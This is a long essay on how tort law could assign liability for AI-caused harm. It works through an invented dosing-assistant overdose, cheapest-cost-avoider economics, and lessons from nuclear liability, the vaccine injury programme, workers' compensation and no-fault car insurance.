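# Simple Rules or Accurate Causes: Assigning Responsibility for Harm Done by AI

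## How law decides who caused a harm, and what a simpler rule gains and loses

Tort law allows people who have suffered harm to make someone else pay for it. Artificial intelligence (AI) strains tort law because several parties usually contribute to one product. A developer trains a model, a deployer (often a different company) puts it to use, and a user types instructions (a prompt) into it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report* that improvements in AI models increasingly come from work done after the initial training, and that general-purpose systems are often adapted to specialized fields. When such a product injures someone, a legal system needs an attribution rule, which determines who is legally responsible for the harm.

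It is hard to write a rule that is both causally accurate and administrable. Causal accuracy is how closely a finding of responsibility matches what each party contributed to the harm. Administrability is how cheaply, quickly and predictably courts, regulators and firms can apply the rule. A law that specifies in advance which one party must pay is easy to apply but may assign responsibility inaccurately. Economists of law have spent more than half a century working out when the gain in administrability justifies the loss of accuracy.

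### Four causes of one overdose

Take an invented case. A software company sells clinics an assistant that calculates drug doses, which it has built on another company's model. A nurse asks for a child's dose, the answer is far too high, and the child suffers permanent brain damage. The loss comes to $10 million. Investigators then find four things wrong:

- The training data contained a dosing table with one figure doubled.
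- The developer had designed the model to give a single confident number and never to query an unclear request.
- The deployer had switched off a check that blocks doses above a set limit, because it raised too many false alarms.
- The nurse had typed the child's weight in pounds where the assistant expected kilograms, which also more than doubles the dose.

Courts start with the but-for test: would the harm have happened without this? Wagner (2024) remarks in *Causal AI* on how well the test has survived decades of criticism. It works for the deployer's setting. With the check on, the assistant would have blocked the dose, so switching the check off was a but-for cause. But suppose that either doubling alone was enough to injure the child. If only the table or only the weight in pounds had been corrected, the other error would still have produced a harmful dose. Under a literal reading of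 the test, then, neither error was a cause of the injury.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, suggest a test that legal theorists devised to cover the whole range of causation cases. Something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the harm. The wrong table, the disabled check and the model's failure to ask about the units would together have injured the child without any mistake by the nurse. The table is a cause because it is a necessary part of that set, and by the same reasoning so is the prompt. It is harder to tell whether the model's design is a cause, because that depends on whether a model with different training would have asked about the units. To find out, someone would have to build that model or estimate its behaviour, and the methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its origins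 have limits of their own.

A factual cause counts in law only if it is also a proximate cause, which means it is close enough to the harm, or foreseeable enough, for a court to hold someone responsible for it. If the doubled figure came from a hobbyist's web page, the hobbyist's typing error helped to injure the child, but hardly any court would hold the hobbyist liable. Wagner treats proximate cause as a normative judgement about the scope of responsibility, and quotes a textbook according to which it has nothing to do with causation.

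In an ordinary civil case, the family has the burden of proving that its account is more likely true than not, but the evidence about the table is on the developer's computers. A legislature can ease this burden with a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court takes as true unless the other side disproves it.

The kind of liability determines what else the family must prove. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, so the family would have to prove carelessness as well as causation. Under strict liability, it need not prove carelessness, but it must still prove causation, so the argument about tables and prompts remains. This makes strict liability less simple than people often assume. Wagner thinks causation matters even more under strict liability because, without a fault requirement, it plays a large part in deciding who should pay.

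Finally, a court may hold several parties jointly and severally liable, which means the family can collect the full $10 million from any one of them. The party that pays can usually pursue the others for their shares. If the deployer has gone bankrupt, the developer bears the deployer's share too.

### What a rule can leave out

An attribution rule can simplify decisions about who pays, whether anyone must prove the causal link, and how several payers divide the damages. These decisions are separate, and people who call for "a simple rule" do not always say which they want to simplify.

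A statute could make the deployer pay for every injury from its product, whoever else contributed, a rule lawyers call channelling. The family would no longer have to choose between defendants, but it would still have to prove that the dose, and not the child's illness, caused the brain damage. A second statute could presume that the dose caused the brain damage without specifying who pays. That would narrow the medical dispute but leave the one between the companies unchanged. A third could require full proof of everything and then divide the damages equally, which would spare the court only apportionment, or assigning each party a percentage.

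A simpler rule can also move the expense of the causal inquiry to a second lawsuit rather than remove it, as when the deployer must pay the family but may then sue the developer. That can still be an improvement, because the child gets the money sooner and the second lawsuit is between two companies that hold the technical records.

### The party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply

The economic case for choosing who pays without a full causal history owes most to Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor and later a judge, whose book *The Costs of Accidents* appeared in 1970. Its premise is that accident law should minimize the combined costs of accidents and of avoiding them. To do that, the law should charge the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply, which Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider, or least-cost avoider. That party need not be the one that contributed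 most to the injury.

Running the system also costs money. Calabresi (2005), in *Neologisms Revisited*, lists administrative cost as one of the four concerns of tort law, along with accident and safety costs, fair distribution, and the spreading of losses across people and time. Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1881 that the person harmed should bear the loss unless there is a good reason to shift it. Calabresi replies that this default, though it sounds cheapest, may no longer be so once the law shifts some losses. If injurers are usually at fault and fault is expensive to prove, it may cost less to make the injurer pay by default.

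The effect on safety comes down to a short formula. Let L be the loss and B the cost of a precaution that lowers the chance of the harm by P. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand treated failure to take a precaution as negligent when B is less than P × L. That is also the point at which the precaution is worth its cost to society. A firm deciding for itself has one more number to consider: q, the chance that a claimant will manage to prove causation. The precaution lowers the firm's expected payments by q × P × L, so the firm takes it only if

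B < q × P × L.

With L at $10 million and P at 0.1, the precaution prevents $1 million of expected harm. If cleaning the training data costs $300,000, the developer will do it only when q, the chance that families can prove the link, exceeds 0.3. If families can prove the link one time in four, cleaning saves the developer only $250,000 in expected payments, so the developer leaves the bad table in the data.

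Now suppose the deployer's dose check costs $200,000 and the clinic's only effective precaution, having a second professional recalculate every dose, costs $2 million. Any one of the three precautions would lower the risk by the same 0.1, and only one is needed.

| Rule | Who acts | Cost of precaution | Expected harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays on proof, q = 0.25 | Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
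| Developer pays on proof, q = 0.5 | Developer | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |
| Developer always pays | Developer | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |
| Deployer always pays | Deployer | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| User always pays | Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Charging the developer when the deployer could have acted more cheaply wastes $100,000. Charging the clinic loses the entire $800,000, because no value of q makes a $2 million precaution worth taking against $1 million of expected harm. So if a legislator cannot tell whether developers or deployers could prevent harm more cheaply, guessing does little damage, as long as the chosen party can act at a reasonable cost and has the money to pay, which a start-up may not.

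Contracts can correct some mistakes. A developer that always pays could offer the deployer $250,000 to switch the check back on, and each would gain $50,000. But if negotiating the deal and verifying the setting cost more than the combined gain of $100,000, the developer will clean the data itself. The clinic could in principle buy the same service, but a clinic that takes its software on standard terms may not know that the check exists.

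The table also doesn't show how much an always-pay rule charges the developer for injuries it cannot prevent. Suppose the developer can reduce the chance of an injury from 0.25 to 0.15. Under an always-pay rule, it can still expect to pay $1.5 million for the remaining injuries, some of them caused by nurses who enter pounds instead of kilograms. The developer adds those payments to its price, and the careful clinic pays as much as the careless one, so the price gives the nurse no reason to take more care. Strict liability does make the developer consider whether each use is worth the injuries that come with it, whereas a careful developer under negligence ignores the remaining harm and may sell its model too widely.

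Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, accepts the search for the cheapest cost avoider as a useful starting point, but objects that Calabresi condemned negligence liability as irrational without studying how it worked in practice. Posner points to later research that found negligence liability did reduce accidents. The same objection applies to the dosing example, because its figures are invented and someone in a real dispute would have to find out what B is for each party.

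### When nobody can tell which cause it was

The formula treats q as an ordinary probability, but in court q can jump from zero to one when the chance that the developer caused the harm passes one half. Suppose there are 100 such injuries, each with a loss of $10 million, and statistics show that the doubled figure caused 40 of them and nurses' prompts caused the other 60. If no evidence can show which injuries belong to which group, each family can show only a 40 per cent chance that the developer's table caused its loss. That is below one half, so every family loses, q is zero, and the developer pays nothing for $400 million of harm. If the doubled figure had caused 60 of the injuries instead, every family would win and the developer would pay $1 billion for $600 million of harm.

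Shavell (1985), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, analysed this problem with a mathematical model. One example is a lung cancer that might have come from medical x-rays, smoking or a chemical plant's discharges. He found that a threshold such as 50 per cent can distort behaviour, because a party whose probability of causation is regularly above or regularly below it bears liability that does not match the risk it creates. The textbook remedy is liability in proportion to probability. Under this rule, the developer pays 40 per cent of each loss, or $400 million in all. That total equals the losses its table caused, even though no single payment matches the facts of its case.

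A rule can therefore be accurate across a whole class of injuries without identifying the cause of each one. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1999) treats the distinction between prospective and retrospective causation as central to the economic literature. Prospective causation concerns how likely a type of conduct is to produce a type of harm, and retrospective causation concerns whether it did so in a particular case. Courts look for retrospective causation, but a developer deciding whether to clean its data can act only on prospective causation, which is mostly enough for incentives.

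Causation may even be easier to study in AI than in drugs or chemicals. Wagner points out that researchers cannot ethically give people a suspected poison to test its effects. But a developer can ask a model the same question ten thousand times, with the dose check on and with it off, without injuring anyone.

### What accuracy is worth

A rule can be called "simple" because people know its content in advance or because it draws few distinctions. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) separates these two properties. It defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content courts decide afterwards. "Every dosing assistant must run a limit check" is a rule, and "Deployers must take reasonable care" is a standard. Rules can still draw many distinctions, as those in a tax code do.

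Rules take more work to write and less to apply. They are worthwhile when the same conduct recurs often, because the lawmaker does the work only once. Rules also make it easier for people to know what to do before they act. Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, gives the example of a dry cleaner disposing of hazardous fluids, who can look up a rule but would otherwise have to guess what a judge might later think proper. The dry cleaner may behave better under the rule even if the judge's eventual answer would have been wiser. Dosing software seems well suited to a rule, since clinics request doses all day. Rare and varied failures seem less suited, and it may take less work to judge them after they happen.

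By the same reasoning, greater accuracy about liability is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed the cost of the extra inquiry. Kaplow observes that a legal system could eliminate every error in adjudication by abolishing adjudication, so a low error count cannot be the aim. Accuracy is valuable because it deters more harmful acts and fewer harmless ones. Shavell lists the costs as lawyers' fees, the disputants' time, and the running of the courts.

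In some settings the extra accuracy has no benefit. *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1996) shows that measuring the harm precisely cannot affect the precautions of an injurer who had no means of knowing its size when choosing them. A careless driver does not know who will be in the road. The developer in the example likewise knew nothing about this child's future earnings, so an award set at the average loss would give it the same reason to clean its data as an exact award would. Accuracy does have an effect when an injurer could have found out the size of the harm, because the prospect of an accurate award makes it worth learning about the risk before acting.

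Kaplow and Shavell's argument about damages also applies to causes. If no developer could have spotted the doubled figure before training, proving years later that it caused the harm will not improve how developers clean data. But if an affordable audit would have found it, the prospect of such proof gives developers a reason to pay for one. Kaplow adds that parties who face a legal question repeatedly and have a lot at stake tend to learn the law, while those who face it once mostly do not. So fine causal distinctions are more likely to change what a developer does than what a nurse types.

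Left to themselves, the parties will often spend too much on establishing what caused the harm. When $10 million is at stake, each company gains from any evidence that shifts liability to the other, whether or not the finding will prevent an injury. Kaplow even suggests that courts should sometimes commit to ignoring truthful information.

### Fairness and repair

All of this treats an injury as a cost to minimise. Jules Coleman, a philosopher of law who studied under Calabresi, came to regret this view. In *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, Coleman (2005) argues that Calabresi replaced the question of whether A should compensate B with the question of what society should do about accidents in general. One could equally say that tort law is about wrongs or the invasion of rights, in which case it matters a great deal who did what. In the dosing case, the deployer knowingly switched off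 a safeguard. A rule that makes the developer pay may prevent just as many overdoses, but the developer could still fairly object to paying for what the deployer did.

Defenders of simple rules can reply that making someone pay is different from blaming them. They can draw on Porter and colleagues, who distinguish legal liability, moral responsibility and causal responsibility. A statute could also state that the payer bears the cost as a condition of doing business. This answers part of the complaint, but it does less for a family that wants to know what happened to their child. Even Kaplow, who thinks courts should aim at consequences, counts legitimacy and people's preference for the truth among those consequences.

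Engineers also learn what to fix from causal detail. Porter and colleagues describe tracing causes as central to investigating incidents and deciding how to reduce future risk. A $10 million payment does not show engineers whether the fault lay in the table, the model's tendency not to ask questions, the disabled check or the box where the nurse typed a weight. A company that always pays has a reason to find out, since the next overdose will cost it another $10 million. It has much less reason to tell anyone else, even though a rival may have trained its own model on the same table.

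## Nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, where fixed rules replaced causal proof

Nuclear law decides in advance who pays for an accident, no matter who else contributed to it, but victims must still prove that radiation caused the damage. The American vaccine injury programme pays from a fund and presumes that the vaccine caused any injury on a recognized list. Both systems have run for decades, so we can see which pressures on manufacturers they removed and who had to replace those pressures. Several researchers now want to copy one or the other for AI.

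### How nuclear claims reach the operator

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recounts that American utilities in the 1950s largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which aimed to guarantee money for victims and to stop the fear of enormous claims from keeping private companies out of the industry.

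Suppose a manufacturer sells a nuclear plant a defective valve, radiation escapes, and a farmer downwind loses a crop. In the United States, the farmer may sue the manufacturer as well as the plant's operator. But the operator's coverage extends to anyone who is liable, so the manufacturer does not bear the loss. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), an industry body, calls this the "omnibus" feature and treats it as the American form of channelling. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Inquiry on Preparation of Report to Congress* (2021) also describes omnibus coverage for work at the government's nuclear sites.

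The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the two main international treaties on nuclear liability, go further by letting the farmer claim only from the operator. The operator can recover the money from the valve maker only if their contract provides for it. It can also recover from an individual who meant to cause the damage.

The farmer may not have to prove carelessness either. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), explains that after a severe release the operator gives up any defence based on its own lack of fault or on the claimant's conduct. The farmer must still show that the release caused a loss.

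The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 showed how much that last requirement matters. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Those payments were quick because nobody had to prove that radiation had caused an illness. But in 1996 a federal judge dismissed the test cases of residents who blamed the accident for their cancers, for lack of evidence that they had received harmful doses, and the last litigation ended only in 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million in all, of which, according to Arceneaux and colleagues, $29 million went to expenses rather than claimants.

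Someone must also make sure the operator can pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current American arrangement for large reactors:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | All 95 participating reactors, up to $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
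| Surcharge | The same reactors, 5 per cent more | about $750 million |
| Anything further | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount or source |

The first three layers total about $16.3 billion, and the industry's liability stops there. Reactor owners pay into the pool only after an accident, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year, so victims of a very large accident might wait years for full payment. The federal government originally promised $500 million on top of $60 million of private insurance. That amount shrank as the industry's coverage grew, and for large reactors it had effectively reached zero by 1982.

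European governments kept a larger formal role. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes three tiers of compensation under the Paris Convention and its Brussels supplement: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the state, and €300 million from the member states together. The Vienna Convention leaves more of these arrangements to each country. Claims generally expire after ten years for property damage and, under later amendments to the Paris Convention, after thirty years for personal injury, which allows for cancers that appear late.

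### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (Tepco's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japan's 1961 channelling law made the operator liable without proof of fault and shielded everyone else from liability. Unlike the American Act, it did not cap the operator's liability.

The law settled whom to claim from, but it had not secured nearly enough money. Arceneaux and colleagues put the non-governmental funds available under Japanese law at about $1.1 billion. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public exceeded $90 billion, and Arceneaux and colleagues, using a different measure, give over $200 billion for the accident. Tepco's liability was unlimited, but it could not pay, so the Japanese government set up a body to finance it. Tepco and the other nuclear operators repay that body over time. By 2025 Tepco had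 paid out more than ¥11 trillion in compensation.

About 3,800 people also sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors. They argued that the design was unsafe and that the law shielding suppliers was unconstitutional. The Tokyo District Court rejected the claim in 2016, and the higher courts left that result in place. American sailors who had joined the relief effort sued General Electric in California. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Japanese law governed their claim, which ended it. None of these courts decided whether the reactor design had made the accident worse, because under a channelling law the answer could not change who paid.

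This was probably good for victims, since a trial over reactor design could have lasted a decade. But it also meant that the suppliers faced no liability for the worst nuclear accident in a generation. Tran reports that when states drafted the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria objected that channelling all liability to the operator put efficiency ahead of justice and let negligent parties escape.

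### Who keeps the plants safe

An American operator faces little liability of its own. If a company with one reactor caused an accident with $90 billion of damage, its insurers would pay the first $500 million. The company would then owe the pool $165.9 million, including the surcharge, the same amount every other owner owes per reactor. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the harm. In the earlier formula, where a firm takes a precaution if it costs less than q × P × L, the operator would replace L with a figure more than 500 times too small. Critics of the Act call the cap an unjustified subsidy for this reason.

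Operators have other reasons for care, though, and the largest is probably the risk of losing the plant. A company whose reactor melts down loses the reactor and its income under any liability rule. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers spent on public claims and litigation. The pool also gives each owner a stake in how carefully the others operate, since an accident at another company's plant can cost it up to $165.9 million per reactor.

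That stake helps explain why the industry polices itself. After Three Mile Island, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, mentions a case in which a utility did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that writes all the liability policies, employs nuclear engineers and adds a surcharge to the premium when an inspection goes badly.

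Some evidence suggests that these insurers can measure risk. Trout reports that the surcharges correlate with the regulator's findings and with the institute's safety index. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while the leading government study's estimate was once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers closer to the truth. This is weaker evidence that insurers reduce risk, because the average premium for a single-reactor site is only about $1.1 million a year, and a surcharge on that is small compared with the cost of running a reactor.

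None of this puts direct pressure on the valve maker. That pressure has to come from the operator, which can inspect parts and negotiate contracts, and from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which reviews reactor designs before they are built. Channelling works tolerably well in nuclear power because a regulator that can refuse a licence examines what liability no longer covers.

### The Vaccine Injury Table

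By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven several American manufacturers out of the market, and officials feared shortages. Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, and the compensation programme it created opened two years later. Claimants file petitions against the federal health department rather than the manufacturer, and a special master, a kind of specialist judge, decides each case.

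The programme's main simplification is a table that pairs each vaccine with injuries and time limits. The version that took effect in 2017, for example, covers a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine. It also covers Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, if it begins between three and 42 days after a seasonal flu vaccine. Someone who develops the syndrome on day 20 need not prove that the vaccine caused it, but the government can still win by proving that something else did.

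Someone who falls ill on day 50 gets no presumption that the vaccine caused the illness. Under a test that a federal appeals court set out in 2005, they must offer a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a plausible interval between the two. The biology may hardly differ between day 42 and day 50. The limit exists so that a special master can check a date in minutes rather than settle a dispute between experts about an immune response, which can last years.

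By 2025 people had filed more than 28,000 petitions. Roughly 12,000 had led to compensation, a similar number had failed, and total payments had passed $5 billion. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reports that about 60 per cent of awards are settlements, in which the government agrees to pay without deciding whether the vaccine caused the injury. Both sides settle to save time and avoid the risk of losing, so a settlement neither proves a claim nor shows that it was false.

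So the table has simplified compensation less than its reputation suggests. New kinds of injury that were not on the list kept emerging, and negotiated settlements resolved many of the cases that the presumption was supposed to resolve. Settling still costs much less than a civil trial, and the programme pays reasonable legal fees even for many people who lose. But the awards are a poor record of vaccines' effects, since a settlement provides almost no evidence about whether the vaccine caused the injury.

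The programme also removed most of the manufacturer's financial reason to prevent injuries. Compensation comes from an excise tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella dose is taxed $2.25. Manufacturers pay the same rate regardless of their injury record. An injured person can reject the programme's decision and sue over manufacturing errors or inadequate warnings, but the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the Act bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

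Public agencies had to supply the missing scrutiny. The Food and Drug Administration licenses vaccines and inspects their production, and together with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention it collects reports of illness after vaccination. In 1999 those reports showed more bowel obstructions than expected among infants who had received a new rotavirus vaccine. The government suspended its recommendation within a year of licensing the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew the product. Investigators found the problem by comparing illness rates across many infants, a causal inquiry that a single compensation case can rarely support.

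Governments made a similar bargain in the COVID-19 pandemic. Tran writes that Covax, the international vaccine-sharing programme, ran a no-fault scheme that covered countries with weak courts and spared manufacturers from lawsuits in dozens of legal systems. The scheme allowed fast, wide distribution, and it again relied on regulators to judge whether the vaccines were safe.

### Proposals to copy these systems for AI

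Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* is the most developed proposal modeled on nuclear liability. It recommends making developers of the most advanced models solely liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Developers would be liable without proof of fault, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Trout points out that bankruptcy already caps what any company pays. A legal cap well above a developer's own wealth, backed by insurance, would therefore secure more money for victims than unlimited liability for a firm that can't pay. Tepco's experience supports this argument.

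In the later article, Trout, who now works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the matter, wants a few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. They would not be allowed to buy it from their own subsidiaries, because a subsidiary would do little to correct its parent's optimism. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and that the market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. A single-reactor nuclear site pays about 0.2 per cent of its limit. Trout proposes pressing developers to form a mutual insurer that they own together. If that fails, Trout would force insurers into a pool like American Nuclear Insurers, which pools nuclear risk.

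Some losses would be too large for any insurer. For these, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers in return for a fee on each large training run. The fee would vary with the risk. Trout criticizes the old federal nuclear fees because they depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant.

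To set the AI fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers. It would reward answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, which in theory makes honesty the best strategy if most others are honest too. Developers would gain from understating the risk, so Trout would fill most of the panel with independent experts and exclude each developer's answer when setting that developer's fee. Trout concedes that the method needs more testing. Even if it made experts answer honestly, they could all be wrong about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

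*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes layered coverage modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, with private insurers paying first and the government covering losses above their limits. In exchange, the government could demand security measures and transparency. The paper describes the government as the third layer of the American nuclear system, but the Act now promises less than that. For large reactors, Congress has committed only to consider further relief and has not said where the money would come from. An AI law that guaranteed payment of the excess losses would be more generous to the industry than current nuclear law.

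Hilbert looks to both the vaccine fund and the nuclear pool because they can pay when nobody can separate the contributions of a data supplier, a developer and a deployer. Hilbert would use pooled funds alongside fault-based liability, which matters because a fund alone does little for safety. Trout argues that national compensation funds create the worst incentives of any form of insurance, and gives the example of an American oil spill fund that relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel. A flat tax on AI use would have the same defect, since careful and reckless developers would pay the same amount per user.

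### Where the comparison fails

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. Sceptics of the parallel tend to overlook one similarity, which is that nuclear insurers also began with almost no accident data. Those insurers still managed to set prices by studying how reactors fail.

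The nuclear comparison is much weaker on who should pay. A reactor site has one licensed operator, which controls the building, the staff and the fuel. Tran asks who the equivalent would be in AI, where a small company in a poor country may build a medical chatbot on a model from a large American developer. The small company could not pay for a disaster. The developer could, but it may know nothing about the clinic where the chatbot runs.

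In the dosing case, channelling liability to the developer would release the deployer that switched off the safety check, just as nuclear law releases the valve maker. That works in nuclear law because the operator and the regulator both have access to the plant. The same rule would make sense for AI only if the developer had similar access to the deployer's settings, through its contracts or its software. Without that access, the law would excuse the party that could have prevented the overdose most easily.

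An AI hazard is also harder to define than a radiation release, which has a place, a time and a dose that instruments can measure. Tran expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", and Trout's suggested criteria (the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the type of threat) would each need a threshold. In Trout's survey of past disasters, insurers coped with dangers they had identified, such as core damage, but not with those they had not imagined, such as the scale of the attacks of September 11, 2001. That record supports compulsory cover for a list of named AI disasters, but it gives much less reason to think that insurers could price harms not on the list.

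The public may also get less in return for protecting AI companies. Congress capped nuclear liability to get a reluctant industry started, and it protected vaccine makers to keep vaccines available for public health. AI companies have needed no such encouragement, and Hilbert puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million. Tran objects that public backing for a mainly commercial technology could let companies keep the profits while taxpayers cover the losses.

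A vaccine-style table would suit only some AI injuries. Vaccines are standard products given at a recorded time, so researchers can compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people and see how many days after vaccination an illness tends to appear. A table might also work for overdoses that occur after a dosing assistant recommends too much of a drug. It could specify the drug, the excess over the safe limit and the hours within which symptoms must appear. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot has no comparable time window, and many other things may have contributed to it. The developer may also have changed the model several times in that period.

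Hilbert suggests a looser presumption for such cases. If an AI system causes a foreseeable type of harm, the court would presume that the system was defective unless the company showed that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The family would not have to prove what went wrong inside the model, but they would still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the death. To presume that as well, officials would need the kind of evidence behind the vaccine table. Hilbert observes that no system yet tracks AI harms, so every count of them is a minimum.

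## Workplace injuries and no-fault car insurance, where the effect on safety was measured

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to show whether the liability rule made them more or less frequent. Factory injuries and car crashes happen every day, and many American states replaced arguments about fault with automatic payment for both. The states did so in different years and to different degrees, so economists could compare the results. Workers' compensation probably reduced deaths in factories, though deaths in coal mines seem to have risen. Several of the more careful studies of no-fault car insurance found roughly 6 per cent more road deaths, but others found no effect.

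### The bargain over workplace injuries

Before 1911 an injured American worker generally had to prove that the employer had been negligent. Even then the employer could win by showing that the worker had accepted a known risk or had also been careless, or that a fellow worker had caused the accident. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, estimate that families whose breadwinner died at work received an average of about half a year's earnings, counting the many families that received nothing.

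Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states adopted workers' compensation, which requires the employer to pay for any injury that arises from the job, whoever was at fault. In return, the worker gives up the right to sue the employer. The payment is more certain than a damages award but smaller, and the early laws replaced at most two thirds of lost wages. In New Jersey, the widow of a man who had earned the national average of $14.83 a week could expect $6.67 a week for nearly six years, which was worth $1,840 as a lump sum. Fishback and Kantor still estimate that the new system was 1.7 to 4 times as generous as the old one, because far more victims received something.

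Under workers' compensation, nobody has to find out whether a press crushed a worker's hand because the owner had removed a guard, a workmate had started the machine early or the victim had reached in to save time. Someone must still decide whether the injury came from work. This was usually easy for sudden accidents. A 1915 survey of bereaved families found that only 2.9 per cent in Ohio and 9.4 per cent in Connecticut received nothing, probably because the death had happened away from the job or the worker had been drunk. The decision is much harder for a disease with several possible causes, such as the lung cancer in Shavell's example.

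A flat insurance premium would give employers no more reason to prevent injuries than the flat vaccine tax gives manufacturers. Insurers therefore use experience rating, in which an employer's premium rises or falls with its own injury record. A very large firm's premium may depend entirely on that record. A small firm pays close to the average for its industry, because one accident in a workshop of ten people could easily be bad luck.

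Suppose that in 1911 a safety guard cost $1,000 and would have prevented one death. Under negligence liability, it would have saved a New Jersey factory owner about $390, or half a year's average earnings. Under workers' compensation, it would have saved $1,840 if the owner's premium closely followed the factory's accident record, so the owner would have had a reason to buy it. In the earlier formula, the reform raised q, the chance of having to pay. In practice, experience rating was only partial in those years, so the incentive was weaker.

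### Deaths at work

Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 survey of American households with new federal data on workplace deaths. They examined how the risk of death varied with workers' compensation benefits, and estimated that death rates would be over 20 per cent higher without the system. By that estimate, workers' compensation was preventing at least one in six of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. The estimate extrapolates from workers with higher and lower benefits to a hypothetical country with none, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

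Higher benefits could also have made work more dangerous, because workers who lose less from an injury may take less care. Economists call this moral hazard. But higher benefits also make each injury cost the employer more, and Moore and Viscusi concluded that the employers' response was strong enough to offset the moral hazard.

The original switch to workers' compensation had more mixed results. Fishback and Kantor cite studies in which fatal accident rates fell in manufacturing after a state adopted it but rose in coal mining. They speculate that accidents cost more to prevent in some industries than in others. This fits how miners worked at the time, usually alone or in pairs in separate underground rooms that a foreman visited only briefly. A mine owner could not easily make sure that a miner propped up the roof before cutting more coal, whereas a factory owner could fence off a machine.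 Still, a miner under a loose roof has a strong reason to be careful whatever his family would be paid if he died, so it is surprising that benefits would make much difference.

These studies concentrate on deaths because records of lesser injuries are less reliable. Workers who can collect without proving fault may report what Fishback and Kantor call "phantom injuries". But John Ruser, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, points out in Workers' Compensation Policy Review (2008) that a firm may keep injured workers on the job to protect its premium. Reported injuries can therefore rise or fall without any change in how dangerous the workplace is. Deaths are hard to invent or conceal, but for the same reason they can't be used to measure how many of the smaller claims are false.

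Ruser also describes the effect of government safety inspections in the United States and Canada as modest. If that is right, financial pressure on employers matters more in ordinary workplaces than in nuclear power, where a regulator can refuse a licence.

### When each driver's own insurer pays

Under the traditional system, a careless driver owes damages to the person they hit, and the driver's liability insurer usually pays. Under no-fault car insurance, each driver's own insurer pays that driver's medical bills and lost wages up to a limit, whoever caused the crash. Victims can sue only if their injuries pass a threshold, which may be a sum of money or a description of severity. Massachusetts introduced the first American scheme in 1971, and 16 states had one by 1975. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, insurance claims show that 70 per cent of crash victims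 in no-fault states could not sue, ranging from 48 per cent in Massachusetts to 79 per cent in Hawaii.

The main aim of no-fault car insurance was to save money. In *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance on Fatal and Injury Accident Rates*, Gallo (1984) cites a 1977 federal review that found no-fault cheaper to run and better at getting payments to victims. The savings did not last. A RAND Corporation study reported by Insurance Journal (2010) found that injury costs under no-fault were 12 per cent higher than in traditional states in 1987 and 73 per cent higher by 2004. The main reason was a sharp rise in medical claims.

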